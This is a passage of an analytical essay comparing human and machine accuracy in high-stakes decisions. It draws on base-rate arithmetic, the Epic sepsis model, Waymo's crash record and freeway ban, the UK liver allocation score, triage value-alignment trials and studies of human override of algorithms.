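With 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity and a base rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. The other 84% are false. The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 cases at different base rates.

| Base rate | Real targets | Targets found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
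|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 32% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |

Developers often test on sets with many real targets, because sensitivity is hard to measure with very few. A system that looks excellent under the conditions in the first row may then be used under those in the third. For even half of its alarms to be correct there, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99%.

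The formula applies to people as well as machines. A doctor or a sentry with the same error rates would raise the same 4,950 false alarms, so rarity alone is no reason to prefer a person. Rarity does make it important to ask what happens after an alarm, because a second scan can clear a healthy patient but a missile strike cannot be undone.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*,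 2021).

About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and was wrong in 88% of its alerts. The rarity of sepsis explains only part of the false alerts, because at the same base rate a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity would have been right in more than half of its alerts. The model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it might have helped some people whom the doctors were slow to treat.

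STAT News reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. It also made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a prediction based on that order partly reflects the doctor's own judgement.

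*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model ranked patients about as well as chance when only predictions from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis were counted. Some of its apparent skill had come from the doctors' own actions. These results concern an old model and are weak evidence of how well newer systems predict sepsis.

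### Errors that every copy shares

Every hospital that used the same version of Epic's model was exposed to the same systematic errors. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, and whether errors are shared can matter more than whether doctors or the model are more accurate on average.

Suppose that doctors miss 10% of a certain kind of tumour and a system misses 5%. If each patient gets one opinion, the system halves the number of missed tumours. If each patient gets two opinions and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, two doctors will together miss only 1% of the tumours (10% of 10%). Two copies of the system will miss the same 5%, so the two doctors do better. Real doctors' mistakes overlap, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, so two doctors would together miss somewhere between 1% and 10%.

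Shared errors can also make many systems fail at once, which is sometimes worse than the same failures spread over time. A hundred driverless cars that each stall once during a year delay a few people, but if they all stall in one city in the same minute, they may block ambulances. An opponent who discovers a shared weakness can cause such failures on purpose.

Where cases are separate, nobody is attacking the system and no second opinion is available, the choice between human and machine should depend on average accuracy. A missed tumour is just as bad for the patient whether one doctor or a thousand copies of a program would have missed it. Shared errors also have one advantage, because a single update can correct every copy, while a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one.

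### Waymo's record on city streets

The strongest evidence that machines can outperform people outside a test comes from driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas, and Waymo publishes how often they crash compared with human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
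|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, that makes 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then makes three adjustments:

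- It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. When two people collide, there is one crash but two drivers have had one, so counting crashes would make people look safer than they are.
- It raises the human injury figure, because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo has to report all of its own to the federal road safety agency.
- It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes.

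Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

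The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27. Their region also includes Oakland and the surrounding area, and they did not correct for unreported crashes. Even against this lower human rate, they found Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco to be about 76% lower than that of people, though they also left out Waymo's most trivial crashes.

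Teoh and colleagues also note that about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. That cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's cars also had fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. Their other reservation is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. This average is the right comparison if the taxi replaces a typical driver, but too lenient if it replaces a sober professional. Waymo knows of no public data on taxi drivers that would allow the second comparison.

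The record is also not entirely a machine's, because a car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote employee. And it covers too few miles to show how many deaths the cars prevent. Human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles at the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, so one or two crashes more or fewer would change the estimate considerably. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the data come only from city roads the company had mapped in advance.

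### The freeway ban

Waymo's taxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. By June 2026 they had driven into highway work zones at least 13 times, according to *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) reports that some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly its whole fleet for a software update (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*).

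The same failure recurred in the autumn. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day a car in San Francisco tried to drive around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". The department reached this view despite the earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

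Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the cars had also failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

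Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, so this is a shared error. It was also harder to correct than the theory suggests, because the cars still drove into work zones in November, after the June update had reached the fleet. People drive into work zones too, but none of these reports includes a comparison of how often each does. The department was alarmed because workers stand in those lanes expecting drivers to understand that the road is closed.

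Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, says in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He wants regulators to judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video", as Smart Cities Dive quotes him.

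He has a strong case on city streets. Waymo's cars appear to have avoided 841 injury crashes there, so it would take hundreds of additional ones to cancel out the benefit. Serious crashes fell even more than minor ones, which is evidence against the worry that machines make fewer but more disastrous errors. Moor could only assume such accident figures in 1979, but they now exist for these streets.

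Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison, so the same data cannot settle the argument about freeways. Its city record may not carry over, either. Nearly everyone who can drive through town also understands a row of cones across a ramp, so an examiner who has seen a learner do the first need not test the other. But Waymo's cars handled crowded junctions far better than people do and still drove past the closure signs. When a machine fails in different ways from people, its success at a task they find hard is weak evidence that it will succeed at one they find easy, so it needs to be tested in each new setting. California's order roughly follows this reasoning. It lets the cars continue to carry passengers on city streets but bars them from freeways until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

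## Is a life-and-death decision a classification?

A crash is bad whoever was driving, so researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers without much argument about values. Decisions about whom to shoot or who receives a donated organ are harder to score because they combine an estimate, such as how likely a man is to be a fighter or how long a patient will live, with a choice about what to do given that estimate. Most of the evidence that machines outperform people concerns the estimate.

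### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a classifier gives a probability, *p*, that a man on a road is a fighter. A false positive (striking a civilian) has a cost C_FP, and a false negative (sparing a fighter) has a cost C_FN. Assume for now that correct decisions have no cost.

The expected cost of striking is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of holding fire is *p* × C_FN. Striking has the lower expected cost when

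*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed fighter, it is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) analyses decisions of this kind, in which different errors carry different penalties.

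| Probability that the man is a fighter | Errors equally bad | Wrongful strike 19 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 0.80 | Strike | Hold fire |
| 0.97 | Strike | Strike |

If the classifier's probabilities are reliable, 80 of every 100 men who receive a score of 0.80 are fighters and 20 are civilians. Two officers could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether to strike.

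How much weight to give each kind of error depends partly on how many people a fighter will kill if he gets away, which a machine might estimate well. But someone must also decide whether killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent a fighter from killing a soldier, and test results cannot settle that. A system could infer these weights from soldiers' past decisions, but it would then learn which risks soldiers had accepted, including any they should have refused.

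Greater accuracy can still make the disagreement matter less. Suppose a better sensor assigns 80 of those 100 men a probability of 0.99 and the other 20 a probability of 0.04. Both officers would now strike the 80 and spare the 20. With a perfect classifier, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the officers' thresholds would no longer affect their decisions. This is a good argument for the counterclaim when people disagree only about how to act under uncertainty.

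The simple formula fails in the case of the girl with the radio, because the Rangers were already sure what she was doing. The formula assumes that a correct strike has no cost, which they did not believe. If a correct strike has a cost C_TP, the threshold becomes C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP), which rises towards 1 as C_TP rises towards C_FN. If killing the girl is at least as bad as letting her report the team's position, no probability is high enough to justify shooting her.

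### Setting the values in advance

Defenders of automation can accept all this and reply that people should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before the machine is switched on. Moor wanted humans to keep control of basic values, and they could do so by setting the machine's threshold. A committee can debate the weighting calmly and in public, whereas a frightened soldier may weigh the errors differently every day.

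A post on a blog of the medical journal BMJ argues that algorithms are useful for allocating donated organs partly because they require people to state their values and how much weight each should have. It gives the example of a new American system in which officials choose factors such as urgency and predicted survival, give each a weight and rank patients by the result. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) argues that the values behind the rule of law even require automating the application of rules. He also distinguishes a conception of law as unambiguous rules, whose application is never controversial, from one in which applying a rule can be controversial. The case for automation is much easier to make on the first conception.

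The rule of proportionality in war, as set out in Additional Protocol I, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If destroying a bridge would delay an enemy brigade by two days and kill four civilians, software might predict both effects accurately, but a two-day delay and four deaths have no common unit. The outcome can show that the prediction was wrong, but not that four deaths were too many, so there is no ground truth against which to score a human's or a machine's answer.

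Some answers are still clearly worse than others. If two attacks would bring the same military advantage, a commander should choose the one that would kill fewer civilians, and software could help to find it. Software could also flag that a commander has accepted ten civilian deaths to destroy a lorry but refused five to destroy a headquarters. A commander could pass these checks by being consistent, yet still be far too willing to kill civilians.

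An army could set limits on civilian deaths in advance. The intelligence officers who described Lavender to Yuval Abraham said that, early in the Gaza war, the Israeli army had permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denied setting such limits by category and said it assessed each target individually. If the officers were right, the limits made decisions faster but replaced the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage that the law requires. A fixed limit doesn't change with the advantage of killing a junior fighter, which depends on what he is doing and what else is happening in the war.

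Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following the law is harder than it looks. There are different kinds of rules, their words vary in meaning, and a person has to consider how they fit together. Different levels of authority may also weigh the same considerations differently, and each new decision has to be reconciled with similar past ones. Schieman treats these difficulties as an ambitious research agenda for engineers, so they are more a reason to doubt present machines than proof that no machine could succeed.

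### The UK's liver score

The UK has tried setting values in advance for a decision that determines who lives. Since March 2018, a national scheme has used a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to choose which adult on the waiting list is offered a liver from a brain-dead donor. A working group formed in 2013 had compared several ways of offering livers and recommended one, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme.

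The score combines 28 facts about the donor and the patient. It is the patient's estimated survival time over the next five years with this particular liver, minus the estimate without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aim as gaining more years of life and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

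The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients, as in this invented example:

| Expected survival | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| With a transplant | 40 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a whole life | 37 years | 11 years |
| Gain within the first five years | 2 years | 4 years |

Both patients would survive the full five years with a transplant, so that part of their scores is the same. The older patient ranks higher because she would die sooner without one. Among patients assessed in Edinburgh, older people also scored higher, with a median of 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over compared with 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures rated their disease as equally severe.

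*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, reports that a patient group warned in 2015 that counting only five years of survival would hide most of what young people stood to gain. The developers chose five years because they lacked longer records. The lack of data therefore affected which patients would have priority, apparently without anyone having argued that years after the fifth should not count.

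The problem became widely known in 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had discovered the score by accident. She found that her doctors knew little about it and could not override it. One liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, which was an exaggeration. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. Young people could therefore get a liver, but these figures don't establish whether they got a fair share.

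The score also had a different fault, a bad estimate. It predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received liver offers. The developers revised the model in 2022. Better prediction can correct such an error, but people must still decide how many years of survival the formula should count. Counting a whole lifetime would move livers from older patients to younger ones, and some people would call that unfair too. Others think that people born with liver disease should come before those who damaged their livers by drinking.

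Narayanan and colleagues say that formulas tend to include values that are easy to calculate, such as years of life. No committee wants to choose the penalty for drinking, so the formula has none. They also see an advantage in written criteria, because doctors used to make these decisions with little formal reasoning or accountability. Patients could criticise the five-year limit because someone had written it down, whereas a doctor's unspoken preference for younger or older patients might have gone unnoticed.

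It is also unclear how many lives the score has saved. Narayanan and colleagues cite follow-up studies showing that it saves more than the system it replaced, but suspect that part of the gain comes from sharing livers nationally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that, before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic affected some of those years, so the range cannot isolate the formula's effect.

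York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* describes a group of language models that simulated a transplant selection committee and accurately identified which patients were likely to benefit. Such models may help a committee predict outcomes, but its members would still have to decide which benefits to count.

Unforeseen events can also force people to reconsider a choice that a committee thought it had settled. When COVID-19 spread in March 2020, officials stopped offering organs to the patient the formula named and let hospitals consider any suitable patient, until the formula returned in July. People noticed that circumstances had changed and replaced the rule without having to approve every transplant. Someone must therefore be able to change the rule, but need not always review each case. The Rangers had no time to wait for a new rule, and if a weapon had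 been choosing the target, a committee's revision would have come too late to help the girl.

### Can moral judgement be written down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no amount of advance planning could solve this problem. The legal philosopher John Danaher sets out their argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
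2. People cannot reduce moral judgement to such a list.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The philosopher John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Another philosopher, Jonathan Dancy, thinks moral judgement doesn't use general principles at all and depends on the details of each case. Even many philosophers who believe in principles say people need judgement to apply them.

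Danaher disputes the first step, because a learned system can infer its own principles from sample cases. This reply is stronger now than in 2015, because language models discuss moral problems that nobody wrote them a rule for. A learned system does follow a mathematical procedure, but that procedure is a huge number of fitted values, nothing like the code of conduct McDowell had in mind.

The second step still causes trouble for learned systems. They need examples with answers, and where thoughtful people disagree, a developer has to choose whose answers to use. The examples are also least likely to cover McDowell's difficult cases. People respond badly to unfamiliar situations too, so whether machines handle these cases worse has to be tested. The argument gives a reason to expect machines to fail but does not prove that they must. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*,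 nevertheless holds that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because of restrictions in their coding.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a machine might make fewer empirical mistakes, by assessing the facts more accurately, or fewer practical ones, by acting at a better moment. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. He doubts that anyone should prefer the soldier.

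His example assumes that someone has already determined which targets were morally wrong. That is feasible when soldiers shoot a farmer they mistook for a fighter, but much harder when the question is whether a lawful attack killed too many people. The three philosophers also object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, an objection that would hold at any error rate.

### Triage when experts disagree

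Medics face a similar problem when they have more casualties than they can treat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment to study whether medics would delegate such choices to software. At the launch, DARPA noted that two experienced military leaders might make different decisions in the same situation (DARPA, 2022). Matt Turek, who managed the programme, described a difficult decision as one on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists (DARPA, 2023).

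Researchers therefore could not score the software by counting correct answers. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) instead describes an "alignment score", which measures how closely the software's choices match a particular person's values and habits. The programme tested whether a higher score made people more willing to let the software decide.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provided a set of triage scenarios in which each answer reflected more or less of a value such as fairness or "moral desert", and tested small language models on them. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. By default, the model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When researchers prompted it to give moral desert a high priority, it chose to treat the other person first.

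Later systems separate the estimate from the decision more explicitly. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) explains that a language model scores each option against the chosen values, and a separate step makes the recommendation. Suppose the model gives "treat the thief first" a score of 0.1 for moral desert and "treat the other person first" a score of 0.9. A medic who cares a lot about desert might have a target of 1, and one who rejects it a target of 0. The system picks the option whose score is closest to the medic's target, so the same scores produce opposite choices for the two medics.

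*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) applied this method to a set of moral questions with six values, each at one of seven levels, which gives 7⁶, or 117,649, possible profiles. The language model needs to score the options only once, and the system can then match any profile, but the scores don't indicate which profile to use.

Classification and moral judgement are less separate here than they were with the fighter on the road. There is usually a correct answer to whether a man is a fighter, even if nobody knows it. But whether an injured thief deserves treatment less than the person who stopped him is a moral question, and the language model answers it before the medic's values enter the calculation. A medic can tell the system how much weight to give to what people deserve, but still depends on the model's assessment of who deserves what.

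In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the approach with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured each person's priorities, such as whether they favoured casualties from their own unit or put their own safety first. Participants then saw decisions by systems that matched their priorities closely, matched them poorly or had not been adjusted, and rated their trust in each system.

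People trusted a system more when its priorities matched their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The effect was clearer when they had to choose between a matched system and an unadjusted one, as they delegated to the matched one in 85% of choices. British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025 and told the medics only afterwards that the decision-maker was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the method but gives no results.

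These experiments show that software can imitate a person's priorities well enough to win their confidence. They do not show that the priorities are good, because a medic who unfairly favours his own unit may trust a system that does the same. Experts can also disagree about a question that has a correct answer. The First Geneva Convention allows "only urgent medical reasons" to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. If the thief and the person who stopped him were soldiers wounded in a war, a medic who treated the less seriously injured one first because he was more deserving would break that rule, and so would a system that copied the medic.

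## Does adding a human reduce errors?

A medic who supervises triage software can reject its recommendations, and many rules rely on this kind of check to catch a machine's mistakes. The check prevents errors only if the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks, such as a fact missing from the file or a detail it misread. The reviewer must also override the software when it is wrong, and even a well-informed reviewer adds errors by rejecting correct recommendations.

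### Counting overrides

A human reviewer can correct more than half of a machine's errors and still increase the total. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer who looks at all of them overrides it 80 times. Thirty of those overrides correct an error, and the other 50 change a right answer to a wrong one. That leaves 20 of the machine's errors and adds 50 of the reviewer's, so the total rises from 50 to 70.

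Grove and Meehl's reply to the broken-leg objection implies that when there are two options and both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. Here, only 37.5% of the overrides were right. With more than two options, an override can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged.

The share of overrides that must be right changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Changing "benign" to "malignant" is then worthwhile if more than 10% of such overrides are right, while changing "malignant" to "benign" requires more than 90%. If all 80 overrides in the example changed "benign" to "malignant", the reviewer would have done a lot of good despite raising the number of errors.

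Reviewers also find it harder to help as machines improve. In another invented example, a reviewer notices 80% of the machine's errors and wrongly rejects 10% of its correct answers.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 101 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When the machine is rarely wrong, most disagreements come from the reviewer's mistakes, just as most alarms are false when the target is rare. A reviewer who knew how accurate the machine was could object less often, but would probably miss more of its errors.

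### Do experts know something the algorithm does not?

Comparing the accuracy of experts and algorithms cannot show whether the experts hold extra information, because they may have it and still combine the facts badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that separates the two. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical in every fact the algorithm uses.
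2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients, then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the doctors' real number of errors.

Suppose two patients look identical in the algorithm's data. A doctor admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping those decisions would create two errors. If doctors know nothing relevant beyond the algorithm's data, their real decisions should fit the outcomes no better than swapped ones do. If swaps create errors much more often than they remove them, the doctors must have noticed something missing from the algorithm's data.

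Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided which patients to admit to hospital. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates a patient's risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts.

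Following the formula would still arguably have led to better decisions. Doctors admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need hospital care but sent home only 24% of those who did not. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have meant admitting 98% of the first group and sending home 33% of the second. The doctors may have known things the score does not include, such as which patients took blood-thinning drugs. An algorithm with access to prescriptions might have the same advantage, so the result applies only to algorithms restricted to those nine facts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents a method for finding groups of cases, such as certain chest X-rays, in which human judgement is likely to improve on an algorithm's predictions.

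A human can also add real information without changing the decision. For example, if doctors treat a disease only when its probability exceeds 0.5, a radiologist's opinion that raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.30 improves the prediction, but the patient goes untreated either way. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a human depends entirely on the cases in which the human's information would change the best action.

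They then measured this with five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays, looking at the tenth of cases in which each radiologist and the software disagreed most. When false positives and false negatives were equally bad, the radiologist's opinion made no difference to the best action in about 11% of those cases. When a false positive was five times as bad, this share rose to about 97%, because the software rarely gave a probability near the new threshold of 5/6.

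By contrast, a person who reviews only proposed strikes could save a civilian if they have even modest extra knowledge and act on it. If the threshold for striking is 0.95, every proposal is already above it, and a doubt that lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.90 should stop the attack.

### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

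| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than humans | −0.54 |
| The same, where humans alone were better than AI | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did no better than the stronger of them alone. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When the task in the same experiment was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

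The experiments behind these averages differed widely, and many of the participants were online workers or students. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Many human-in-the-loop rules require this arrangement, and the results are good evidence about it, but not about every way of combining people and machines.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the small share of results that included a test of the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in health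 care and found that human-AI teams outperformed both partners less often than expected.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why such combinations disappoint. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

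The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI lacked, so they had useful knowledge to add. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' assessments would have an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

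The radiologists missed this gain partly because they gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose a disease has a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, raising the probability to 50%. If the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow and the radiologist triples the odds again, they count the same evidence twice and reach 75%, and a healthy patient may receive treatment as a result.

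### People working with language models

Early trials of language models also found that doctors did not diagnose better when they could use a model that outperformed them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and half had only the usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

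That result is now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and doctors' familiarity with them have changed. A later trial was more encouraging, even with the same model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The trial therefore did not show that adding a doctor improved on the model's own decisions.

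Patients have more trouble than doctors using a model's knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details or failed to act on a correct suggestion. These people were seeking advice, not checking a machine's decisions, but the trial shows that people using a model can be much less accurate than the model alone.

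*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a similar result from a Yale trial of business work. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave most of them one of 13 language models. Experts graded the results out of 7. On analytical and writing tasks, people alone averaged 3.5 and people with a model averaged about 4.35, however capable the model was. The best models by themselves scored about 6.

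Merali concludes that people made the strongest models' work worse. Participants may also have got worse answers from the start by giving the model only part of the task. They were using AI to do their own work, so the trial does not directly test professional reviewers. It does show that a better model does not necessarily lead to a better final result when a person works with it.

### Judges and child-welfare workers

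Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real overrides by bail judges in a large American city, who received a risk score and a recommendation but could ignore both. The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge would not look less accurate merely for releasing more people.

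On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than it. As in the New York study, these figures rest partly on estimates, but several methods gave similar results.

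Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information outside the file. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Requiring any judge to approve the algorithm's decisions would add errors in this city, but requiring a skilled judge to approve them could remove some. Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups, so a court would have to identify the skilled judges by tracking the results of each judge's overrides.

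The best evidence for a human check comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a computerised risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's account and other records, which could show that a score did not fit the family.

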